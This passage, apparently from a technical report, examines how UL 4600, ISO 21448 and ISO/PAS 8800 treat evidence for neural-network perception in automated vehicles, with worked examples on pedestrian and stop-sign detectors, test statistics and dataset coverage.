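The last subject is change after deployment, for which the scope lists software updates and upgrades as well as new types of object and new behaviour on the road. For example, a detector trained before rental e-scooters became common will encounter people who stand upright and move at the speed of a cyclist. The developer may retrain it, but the old test results and any old proofs do not automatically apply to the retrained network. Safety performance indicators, which are field measurements tied to claims in the safety case, are meant to show when the developer needs to respond.

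According to Pavlitska and colleagues' comparison of standards, UL 4600 covers all five of the network limitations they study: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. This coverage is wide, but developers can't tell from it how much evidence is enough.

### Verification, validation and formal methods

The chapter on verification, validation and testing covers approaches, methods and updates to the safety case, according to The Robot Report. A separate chapter covers tool qualification, meaning the grounds for trusting the software that produces the evidence, and neither chapter sets a pass mark. The scope also requires developers to consider whether their simulation models are inaccurate or incomplete, so even a large number of simulated kilometres is weak evidence unless they can show that the simulator resembles the road.

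UL 4600 does set some minimum evidence for perception. In the voting draft, as Hoss and colleagues report, clause 8.4.1 concerns the claim that perception performs acceptably. The developer must support this claim with at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate, and may add other relevant metrics. A false negative (FN) is an object the system misses, a true positive (TP) is one it finds, and a false positive is a "ghost" that isn't there. The false negative rate is

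$$\frac{FN}{FN + TP}.$$

Developers have to defend several choices in how they measure and report even the compulsory metrics. If pedestrians appear 10,000 times in a set of labelled video frames and the detector misses 60 of these appearances, the false negative rate is 0.6%. Those misses could be single frames from 60 different encounters, which the tracking software can bridge. They could also be 60 consecutive frames of one person. At 30 frames a second, the car would then fail to see that person for two seconds, in which it travels about 28 metres at 50 kilometres per hour. The false positive rate is harder to define, because nobody can count all the empty places where the detector correctly reported nothing. Developers often report false detections per image or per hour instead.

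UL 4600 almost certainly does not require formal verification, because the first edition's scope rules out mandating specific methods for most of the required work. Formal methods could still be among the recommended or highly recommended prompt elements, but the secondary accounts do not settle this. Hoss and colleagues mention no such element, but they reviewed the draft only for its requirements on perception testing. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), from a British-Japanese project on assuring autonomous vehicles, lists UL 4600 among the standards that require a safety case and includes formal verification of machine-learning algorithms in its supporting notes. This suggests that formal evidence can fit into such a case, but not that UL 4600 recommends it. Anyone who registers with UL can check the current edition online for free.

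How strongly formal verification was recommended would matter more than whether it was mentioned. A developer could ignore it if it were only recommended, but would have to record a reason for leaving it out if it were highly recommended. An assessor could then ask whether that reason was good enough.

### A pedestrian detector in changing light

Suppose a developer claims that a pedestrian detector keeps working when the brightness of the scene changes. The ODD is a set of city streets by day and at dusk, including two road tunnels. The developer first offers a report of a test in which engineers ran the detector on 5,000 labelled daytime images, each at seven brightness settings from 40% to 160% of the original. The detector missed 0.4% of pedestrians in the unaltered images and 0.9% at the darkest setting, within the developer's limit of 1%.

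The developer later adds a proof about 500 of those images. For each image *x*₀ in which the detector finds the pedestrian, the property is

$$\text{for every } b \in [-20, 20], \quad f(x_0 + b\mathbf{1}) \in A,$$

where *b***1** adds the same amount *b* to every pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255, with any result outside the scale cut off at its end. The set *A* contains the outputs that include a correct box around the pedestrian. The verification tool proves the property for 470 images, finds a counterexample for 10 and runs out of time on 20.

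An assessor would probably begin with the ODD, where both pieces of evidence have the same weakness. They rely on darkened daytime photographs, which lack the sensor noise, blur from longer exposures and headlight glare of real low light. At a tunnel exit, part of the image may go completely white, and no network could detect a pedestrian in that part. The proof also covers a smaller range of brightness changes than the tests. At 40% brightness, a mid-grey pixel drops from 128 to 51, a change of 77 steps, while the proof covers changes of up to 20. The developer needs recordings from dusk and from the tunnels, whichever method it uses next.

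The test report and the proof differ more in their assumptions. The report's 35,000 results come from 5,000 photographs in seven versions each. Versions of the same photograph are not independent trials, and photographs from a dozen drives may show the same few streets. An assessor would want to know how many separate places and pedestrians the sample contains, and who checked the labels. The proof needs no statistics inside its range, but it assumes that the network in the car behaves like the one analysed mathematically, and rounding or compression may have altered it. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) handles a similar gap by turning the formal models in a proof into requirements on the real components, which the developer then has to show that each component meets. It also matters how the team picked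 its 500 images. If it picked the ones that the tool could handle, they may also be the easiest for the detector.

Both methods rely on software that could be wrong. A caching error in the test script might return the unaltered image's result at every brightness setting, making the detector look more stable than it is. A bug in the verification tool might report a proof that doesn't exist. In this case, the proofs are easy to check. An ordinary camera image stores whole-number pixel values, so there are only 41 possible brightness shifts from −20 to 20. The developer can run all 41 on each of the 500 images, for 20,500 runs in total. If the detector fails on an image with a reported proof, the tool has a bug.

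It is unclear why the developer needed a proof, since those runs already check every image the camera could produce by such a shift. A proof is more useful when contrast changes along with brightness, or when different parts of the image change separately, because there are soon too many combinations to test.

Finally, the assessor would ask how each result supports the claim. The test report gives a miss rate, but the developer has to justify the 1% limit from the item's overall risk and show which pedestrians the detector missed and how close they were. For 470 images, the proof shows that a small exposure error will not make the detector lose a pedestrian it has already found. It does not show how many pedestrians the detector misses, so it cannot replace the rates that clause 8.4.1 of the draft requires. If *A* allows extra boxes as long as the real pedestrian has one, the detector could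 also satisfy the property while detecting pedestrians who aren't there, which would make the car brake unnecessarily. The 10 counterexamples count as failed tests.

A sensible safety case would support its main claim with the tests and a narrower claim about exposure error with the proof. UL 4600 allows this combination.

### Who checks the argument

UL 4600 provides for two kinds of check, self-assessment and independent assessment. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, last updated in September 2021, describes self-assessment as a substantive technical review that draws on expertise within the development team, so the developer's own reviewers are the people most likely to ask the technical questions above. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, meaning that every claim is linked to its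 evidence. An assessor who kept to that role would notice if the brightness claim had no evidence, but might not notice that darkened photographs are a poor substitute for real dusk conditions.

The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer. Mobility Engineering reported that Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside body, such as a TÜV testing firm, but the standard did not require one. Some developers do more than the minimum. The self-driving truck company Aurora, for example, had an outside audit. The second edition, in March 2022, revised the provisions on external versus independent assessment and on self-audit versus self-assessment, so the current wording may differ from these early accounts.

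Outsiders learn little from the assessment. According to Koopman, the assessment report covers how far the developer has met the standard's requirements but does not reveal the safety case, and the developer doesn't have to show technical details to the public or to any other company. There is no special certificate, and Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, only "the people in the room" know about it.

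### Does a goal-based standard let weak evidence pass?

A goal-based standard states what a developer must show and leaves the method open, while a prescriptive standard fixes the method or the pass mark. Critics of UL 4600 have focused on its lack of a pass mark. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), a survey, lists as a limitation of UL 4600 that it offers no benchmarks for road testing and no criteria for safety or performance. Koopman and Widen themselves acknowledge that the definition of "safe" gives latitude to whoever writes the safety case. If the assessor is in-house and the report is confidential, a developer with little test evidence could set a lenient limit, meet it, and have a colleague confirm that the paperwork is complete.

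Koopman replies that fixed methods would lock in outdated technology. When the first edition appeared, companies had not agreed on sensors, software or a way to test them, so any prescribed test would have suited some designs and obstructed others. In comments to the American standards agency NIST, UL also called its usual prescriptive approach to product safety impractical for autonomous products. Koopman argues that UL 4600 lets developers build whatever vehicle they like, but strictly requires them to follow its rules when they explain why the vehicle is safe. He compares it with an infusion pump standard that helps ensure nobody overlooks a hazard on a known list.

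Events since then support part of this reply. Koopman expected a new edition every year or two, but UL has published none since March 2023. If that edition had prescribed tests for the networks of its day, developers would still be working with those tests. A standard that leaves the choice of tests open goes out of date more slowly, and engineers still use this one. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats it as a current framework for automated driving. The prompt lists lack this advantage because they cover only hazards people had thought of by 2023.

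But the reply only addresses prescribing technology, and a standard can require stronger evidence without doing that. Clause 8.4.1 of the draft already does this on a small scale, since any perception system can miss objects or report ones that aren't there, and a developer can count both kinds of error. A standard could also demand more of the safety argument itself. Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases, calls for more rigour, probabilities attached to evidence, and explicit "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) discusses this approach alongside UL 4600. For the pedestrian detector, "the darkened images do not resemble dusk" is a defeater, and the developer would have to answer it in writing before anybody signed off.

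UL 4600's open approach lets developers use a good formal proof without asking anyone's permission. It may also never require them to explain why they don't have one, even for a property that is easy to state exactly, such as robustness to a uniform change in brightness.

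## How do scenario arguments and data coverage stand in for proof?

The argument in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 supports a weaker claim than a formal proof does, but for a much wider range of inputs. The developer searches for situations in which the network fails, reduces the dangerous ones, and then collects enough test results to argue that any undiscovered failures are rare. ISO 21448 covers the driving situations, and Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data.

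The public preview of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) contains the introduction and all the definitions, but only the headings of the later clauses. For those clauses, this section relies on the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental.

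### Four kinds of scenario

A scenario in ISO 21448 is a sequence of scenes on the road, together with the actions and events that connect them. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas:

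| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The goal is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. Suppose an emergency-braking system uses a camera network to recognise vehicles ahead, and the network mistakes one kind of overhead road sign for a lorry. Until somebody notices the error, driving towards such a sign belongs to Area 3. When a test car brakes for one, the scenario moves to Area 2. It moves to Area 1 once engineers have fixed the problem and tested the fix.

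The developer does not have to eliminate every known or unknown hazardous scenario, but must show that the remaining risk from each group is acceptable. Clause 10 of ISO 21448 covers known scenarios, which engineers can build tests for. They cannot do this for unknown scenarios, so the methods recommended in Clause 11 include exploring real traffic and testing a fleet over a long period.

The rate at which new scenarios turn up indirectly measures how many remain unknown. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) discusses the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets a person must buy to complete a set of cards, including the version in which the number of cards in the set is unknown. A standard estimate of the chance that the next observation will be a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the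 total number of observations. If engineers have classified 200,000 stretches of driving and 40 types of scenario appear only once, that chance is about 1 in 5,000. Engineers can't tell from this estimate how many of the new types would be dangerous.

### From a network's weakness to a triggering condition

In ISO's example of a misread road sign, the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the misidentification, and the functional insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy in that circumstance. ISO calls the resulting wrong output of a single element an "output insufficiency". This contributes to hazardous behaviour if it makes the car brake unnecessarily, since another driver may then hit the car from behind.

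Under Clause 6, engineers can drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis if every hazard it causes is generally controllable or harmless. Unnecessary braking on a motorway is neither, so engineers must look for its causes. Clause 7 has separate headings for causes in planning algorithms, in sensors and actuators, and in foreseeable misuse.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two causes. An automated car follows a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors have only a limited view of the lorry's load, so the car doesn't increase its distance. If the ice falls, the car makes an evasive manoeuvre that its designers specified badly. The limited view is a performance insufficiency, and the manoeuvre is an insufficiency of specification, which better sensors would not correct.

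The developer then changes the system or restricts its use, and repeats the analysis. For the road sign, engineers might retrain the network with more pictures of signs, or let the car brake only when its radar also detects an obstacle. With the radar check, the network's mistake alone can no longer cause braking. ISO calls the network's weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only in combination with a weakness in another element.

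The search depends on what people think to look for. In UL Solutions' interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala reports that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, although about 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. A neural network may also fail on a texture or pixel pattern that has no name and would not appear in a list of weather, lighting and road types.

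### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

An acceptance criterion limits risk to a level that is not unreasonable, for example at most one accident in a certain number of kilometres. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", and it sets how much evidence the developer needs, for example an endurance run of a certain length with no hazardous behaviour.

ISO 21448 accepts several principles for choosing the criterion. The developer can reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, match a comparable existing system, keep the added risk small compared with people's natural risk of death, or show that the system prevents more harm than it causes. These principles can give different limits for the same car, so the developer has to justify the choice.

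An annex works through the case of unnecessary emergency braking, which must not be more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The average distance between such collisions is

$$B = \frac{M}{A},$$

where *M* is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers in some country cover 600 billion kilometres and have 200,000 such collisions, *B* is 3 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2, which the annex allows for, would permit one unnecessary braking per 6 million kilometres.

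Betschinske and colleagues point out that this benchmark is strict because it overstates the harm of unnecessary braking, which does not always cause a collision. They add that it is also lenient because it compares the system with all human rear-end collisions, including some that emergency braking cannot prevent.

Putze and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, find a more basic problem in how ISO 21448 uses the term "acceptance criterion". The standard defines it in terms of harm but also applies it to hazards and hazardous behaviour without explaining how. If one unnecessary braking in 50 leads to a collision, a limit of one event per 6 million kilometres is 50 times stricter when engineers count brakings than when they count collisions. The standard also leaves "hazardous behaviour" undefined, although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency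 depend on it. The paper proposes defining hazard only in terms of harm and basing the other terms on that definition.

The wording of ISO 21448 matters because regulators refer to the standard. According to the same paper, United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and Germany's rules on autonomous vehicles accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

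### What a failure-free test shows

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a network fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer therefore needs about three million independent encounters without a miss to show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. With one miss in *n* encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4.7 million encounters.

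This limit is stricter than the estimate in BMW's three-sensor example, where no misses in 1,000 encounters gave a miss probability of 1/1002. That estimate averages the plausible values, whereas the 95% limit for the same data is 3/1000, about three times as high.

The same reasoning works for distances if failures follow a Poisson distribution, which Betschinske and colleagues adopt from the ISO 21448 annex. Cars with the emergency-braking system would have to drive a total of about 18 million kilometres without braking unnecessarily, three times the permitted average distance between such failures. A hundred test cars that each cover 50,000 kilometres a year would need 3.6 years. The Poisson distribution applies only if failures are independent and their expected number grows in proportion to distance. Neither condition holds if every failure happens at the same three motorway signs. A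 test fleet could then record no failures because it never passes those signs, even though a commuter who does might experience one every morning.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this arithmetic to deaths. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. RAND calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* gives a requirement of 2 to 11 billion kilometres for developers who rely on field testing alone.

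Such distances are more achievable than they used to be. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* mentions that the robotaxi company Waymo has driven more than 100 million autonomous miles, but those miles are direct evidence only about the software that drove them.

Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap", in which a company builds a car and then finds that it needs a large fleet and many years to demonstrate that the car is safe. The current draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests a way around it. Betschinske and colleagues report that, under the draft, the appropriate amount of road testing for a car that drives itself while the driver looks away is about the same as for today's supervised systems. That amount is affordable, but it is based on industry practice rather than an acceptance criterion, so most of the safety argument has to rest on other evidence.

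### Why video frames are poor trials

Consecutive camera frames show almost the same scene, and a network that detects a pedestrian in one frame will very probably detect the same pedestrian in the next, so the frames are not independent trials. If they were, a developer could demonstrate a one-in-a-million failure rate with three million frames, which a camera recording 30 frames a second produces in about 28 hours.

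Statisticians use a rough correction for such groups of similar observations. If each encounter supplies *m* frames whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With 100 frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, three million frames are equivalent to about 33,000 independent trials. Even with no misses, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 11,000. The correction also assumes that the encounters are independent, which is doubtful if they all come from the same few streets on one sunny afternoon.

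Similarity between training and test data causes a different problem, because it inflates the network's test score. If a developer puts alternate frames of a video into the two sets, for example, the network is tested on near copies of images it was trained on. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes a study of two public datasets used to train networks that draw road maps. The same places often appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets by location, measured performance fell significantly.

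Redundant sensors reduce the amount of test data needed only if they rarely fail together, and demonstrating that also requires data. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates how many frames would demonstrate better-than-human perception with redundant subsystems. Even the most favourable case needs about 5 billion frames, or more than five years of continuous video at 30 frames a second. The paper adds that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

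The 3/*n* limit also holds only for the mix of conditions in the sample. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% otherwise. In a city where 1% of encounters happen in fog, the overall miss rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.002,$$

or 0.2%. On a coast where 20% of encounters happen in fog, the same detector misses 2.1%. A test in the city, however large, says nothing directly about the coast.

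### Data coverage in Clause 11 of ISO/PAS 8800

Because test results depend so heavily on the data, ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as needing its own safety engineering. The headings in ISO's preview cover a dataset's lifecycle from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. According to Hawkins's restatement of the requirements, the developer must define such a lifecycle and repeat its steps when the safety requirements change or the system shows weaknesses in use.

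Dataset safety analysis takes up about six of the clause's sixteen pages. It is used to find dataset insufficiencies, trace their causes, and determine whether they could make the network violate a safety requirement. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes four established techniques for this. In one, HAZOP, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For pedestrians at night, "no" would mean that the recordings contain none, and "wrong" might mean that annotators had labelled shadows as people.

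The developer must also be able to trace each data requirement to the safety requirements. For example, a developer could use BMW's 50-metre pedestrian requirement to derive a requirement that the data include pedestrians at all distances up to 50 metres, with measured distances accurate to perhaps 10 centimetres. If a higher speed limit later raises the 50 metres to 70, the developer can then trace which data requirements have to change.

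Hawkins uses four criteria to judge the data, but does not list them among the document's own requirements:

- Relevance means that the data resemble what the car's sensors will record where it operates.
- Accuracy mostly concerns labels, such as whether each box encloses the whole object.
- Balance concerns how many examples there are of each class.
- Completeness means that the data cover the relevant combinations of conditions, such as fog at night.

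*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* attributes a longer list of properties to ISO/PAS 8800, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence, but not balance.

Label accuracy limits how low a failure rate a test can measure. If annotators overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, the test cannot establish a miss rate of one in a million, because nobody knows whether the detector found the overlooked people. Many companies use another neural network to produce labels and have people check them. If both networks miss a person in dark clothing and the checkers do too, the test records no error.

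The worked examples in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* show that meeting a data requirement is useful evidence only if the requirement itself is right. One example requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set. A tool can check this instantly, but even if all the frames were independent and the network passed every one, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be about 0.14% per frame. Another includes only pedestrians who are at most 70% hidden, with test cases at 69.9%, 70.0% and 70.1%. A dataset can meet this requirement and provide no evidence about how the network handles a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked car.

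### Coverage and failure rates need different data

Developers can measure a dataset's completeness with k-projection coverage, which *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) uses to check whether the dataset contains the possible combinations of conditions. With *k* set to 2, it counts pairs. Ten conditions, such as weather and time of day, with four values each have more than a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of values, so a few dozen well-chosen images could cover every pair. Full coverage therefore shows that the developer hasn't left out an obvious pair, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the network fails in any of them.

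Sahu and Carlan added test data in this way for two networks, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. Measured performance fell in both cases, which they count as a success because the new data exposed weaknesses. The method's suggestions can include implausible images, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so engineers have to filter them.

A dataset that is good at exposing weaknesses gives a misleading failure rate. If half of its test encounters took place in fog, the detector above would miss about 5% of pedestrians, 25 times its real rate in the city. Hawkins also advises against balancing verification data the way developers balance training data. A developer can keep two test sets, one for finding failures and one for estimating their rate, or measure the rate in each condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs. Weighting works only if the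 developer knows those frequencies and has enough independent encounters in each condition.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide a dangerous weakness. Madala gives the example of a pedestrian detector that is 95% accurate overall but may do much worse for some groups of people. Such a detector would make 500 errors among 10,000 pedestrians. If 200 of those pedestrians carried umbrellas, it could miss all 200 and still be 95% accurate.

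### Methods in use

The published work on SOTIF is mostly about scenarios, testing and risk analysis. Patel and colleagues selected 51 papers from 1,014 search results for their review. They introduce work including scenario-based testing, combinatorial testing, and a filter that helps a car locate itself in fog. They also include formal methods among the topics, but they propose future research on uncertainty in perception and better ways to model scenarios and generate tests.

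The introduction to ISO 21448 gives similar examples, including technical reviews, tests with high scenario coverage, deliberate injection of triggering conditions, simulation and long-term vehicle testing, but not proof. The bibliography does cite a formal model of safe driving by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. That model sets rules for how a car should behave around other vehicles, such as how much distance to keep, but it does not establish that a network has detected them.

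These methods have gaps that their users acknowledge. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found that every one had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road tests. Sahu and Carlan note that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. UL Solutions also considers it an open question how to link vehicle-level criteria to targets for a network.

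### What tests and proofs each leave open

The two kinds of evidence support different statements. Let *D* be the distribution of inputs the car meets in use. With enough independent samples from *D*, a developer can state with 95% confidence that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[f(x) \notin A(x)\bigr] \le \delta,$$

where *A*(*x*) is the set of acceptable outputs for input *x* and δ is the permitted failure rate. A proof of local robustness has no confidence level and doesn't depend on *D*, but it applies only to the small set of inputs around one image.

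A network can satisfy the statistical claim and still fail the other. It might detect pedestrians in three million independent encounters, even though each of those images has a slightly altered version in which it would miss the person. Such alterations hardly affect the failure rate if they almost never arise by chance, but they matter a great deal if somebody produces them on purpose.

A network that reports a pedestrian in every image is useless, yet it is perfectly robust around every picture of a pedestrian. Even for a sensible network, proofs of robustness around 10,000 images cover a negligible share of the images a car's cameras will capture, so they put no useful limit on the network's overall failure rate.

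Some methods apply statistics inside the small set. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes RoMA, a tool that makes random changes of limited size to an input and estimates how often they lead to an error. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes while the exact method took hours. If the 1% means one percentage point, the estimates are far too coarse for a target of one in a million. RoMA also assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution after a suitable transformation, and it does not measure resistance to deliberate attacks.

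Acceptance criteria are usually rates, so statistical evidence suits them better than proof does. A proof can contribute to a rate only if the developer also knows how much of real driving the proof covers. The developer may be able to estimate this for position errors. If a proof covers every GPS error up to 5 metres on a given recording, and the receiver stays within 5 metres 99.9% of the time, GPS errors can cause a wrong output on that recording at most 0.1% of the time. A proof about small changes to the pixels of one photograph covers practically no real driving.

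## How is a stop-sign detector verified under ISO/PAS 8800?

In the fullest public example, which Hawkins wrote for BSI, the developer verifies a stop-sign detector mainly by measuring its average score on images chosen to cover the expected weather, lighting and damage to signs. Mathematical proof could support one part of the argument, the claim that the detector still works in fog. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) work through an almost identical case in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and call it illustrative, so the numbers demonstrate how to make such an argument and don't measure the performance of any real detector.

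The detector is part of a driverless car with several sensors. Ordinary software first evens out the brightness of each camera frame and resizes it. It may reject a frame that is too dark or too noisy, in which case the car can enter a safe state. A neural network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. Other software tracks the signs from frame to frame and decides what the car should do.

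### Three requirements for each frame

Hawkins derives three requirements for the network from the car's braking distance and an unstated limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles:

- It must detect a stop sign, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report one in less than 1% of frames. (Hawkins's own wording is ambiguous, and this is the clearer version from the 2025 paper.)
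- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At 50 kilometres per hour and 30 frames a second, the car records about 170 frames over those 80 metres, so the network has many chances to find each sign. Suppose the decision software looks at ten frames and accepts a stop sign if at least five of them contain one. If the network misses each frame independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that it misses six or more is

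$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{10-k}\approx 2.8\times 10^{-6}.$$

On roads with two stop signs per mile, the car would overlook one sign in about 180,000 miles.

A second network might detect every sign except the 5% that stand in thick fog, which it misses in all ten frames. It would still meet the 95% requirement, yet the car would overlook 100 signs in 1,000 miles. A requirement stated per sign, or separately for fog, would distinguish the two networks.

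The percentage also depends on how the car moves. A car that queues near a stop sign for ten seconds adds 300 frames in which the sign is large and easy to detect. These frames raise the percentage without making the next approach any safer.

False detections raise the same problem. At 30 frames a second, a rate just under 1% per frame allows almost 18 false stop signs a minute. The tracking software can filter out isolated ones, but not a red advertising board that the network misclassifies as a stop sign in frame after frame.

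### What an average precision of 0.90 means

The developer next translates the three requirements into a score that machine-learning engineers can measure. Hawkins chooses mean average precision (mAP) and requires at least 0.90 for stop signs.

To calculate it, engineers first decide which boxes count as correct. They use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which boxes with areas of 6 and 9 overlap in an area of 1, so the IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1), or 1/14. A common rule accepts a box if its IoU is at least 0.5. Hawkins does not state a threshold.

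The network also gives each box a confidence score. As engineers lower the confidence they demand, the network finds more of the real signs (its recall rises), but more of its reports are usually false (its precision falls). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision *p* against recall *r*:

$$AP=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr.$$

The mean is normally taken over all classes of object. For stop signs alone there is only one class to average.

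An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee the 95% detection rate. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the stop signs in the test frames, never reports a false one, and gives no box for the other 10%. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 after that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It meets the average precision requirement but falls short of the required 95% detection rate. Average precision also summarises performance across all confidence thresholds, while the car will use only one.

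The link to the 1.2-metre requirement is even weaker. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away might appear about 9.4 pixels wide in the camera image. If the predicted box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall, the IoU is still about 0.82. But a car that estimates distance from the box's size would place the sign about 72 metres away, an error of nearly 8 metres.

Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the threshold, and proposes showing that an IoU bad enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. This is the wrong way round, because to rely on mAP the developer has to show that every detector that meets that requirement also meets the distance requirement. According to the 2025 paper, a single number can rarely define safe performance. Here it would be safer to keep the miss rate, false-detection rate and position error as separate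 pass criteria.

### 1,728 combinations of conditions

A further requirement is that the score of 0.90 hold across six features of the environment, which Hawkins describes as a simplified list:

| Feature | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscured part of the sign | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
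| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

These levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. One data requirement is that the developer obtain samples of every viable combination. The full dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, or some 1,200 per class on average. It therefore has fewer images of stop signs than there are combinations, even before the developer sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing.

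Some combinations of conditions are unrealistic. If the developer rules out glare in high fog and glare in the dark, 1,080 combinations remain. An even spread would give each about one image, but the images will be spread unevenly because most driving takes place in ordinary weather past undamaged signs.

One image per combination would not establish a failure rate. To show a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence for one combination, a developer needs 59 independent images without a miss. All 1,080 combinations would require about 64,000 stop-sign images, more than 50 times as many as an average class contains. Full k-projection coverage with *k* = 2 would require covering only 183 pairs of levels, but a network that detects signs under each pair may still fail when fog, darkness and a branch across the sign occur together.

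Hawkins checks the relevance of the data as well as its coverage. The pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developer removes signs that British roads don't have. The target car's camera differs from the one that took the pictures, but has comparable performance and the same resolution. These checks don't cover where signs appear in the picture. Germans drive on the right, so most of their stop signs appear on the right of the picture, while most British ones appear on the left. A detector that has learned where signs usually appear could therefore do worse in Britain than its score on German test pictures suggests.

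### What synthetic images assume

The developer finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones. It uses simple mathematical formulas to add fog to existing pictures, and generative AI to add glare and rain. People then inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images to check that they are relevant and accurate.

This method is inexpensive, and it lets engineers vary the fog while keeping everything else the same. But the results hold for real fog only if the network responds to real and synthetic fog in the same way. Looking at the pictures doesn't establish this, because a network can respond to patterns that people don't notice. Real weather also changes more than the view of the sign. Rain leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, and drivers switch on their headlights.

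People outside the development team create the verification dataset, and they include extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They use synthetic images where they can't find real ones. If the same fog formula produced both the training and verification images, the network could score well because it has learned the formula. To help test for this, the developer could compare the miss rate on a modest set of real foggy pictures with the rate on synthetic pictures of similar fog density, and rely on the synthetic ones only if the two rates agree.

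Independent verification data also corrects for the bias introduced when the developer chose the network. The team trains many versions of YOLO ("you only look once"), a widely used type of object detector, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. It then picks the version that best balances missed and false signs on the internal test data. That version's internal score is likely to be too high, because the best of many candidates usually owes a little of its score to chance.

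### How DeepCert checks haze

Hawkins considers fog particularly challenging for the car's sensors and wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The developer checks this with DeepCert, a tool that Hawkins says provides both test and formal verification evidence. The selected network, "Model 3b", has a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.9 at haze levels up to 0.5.

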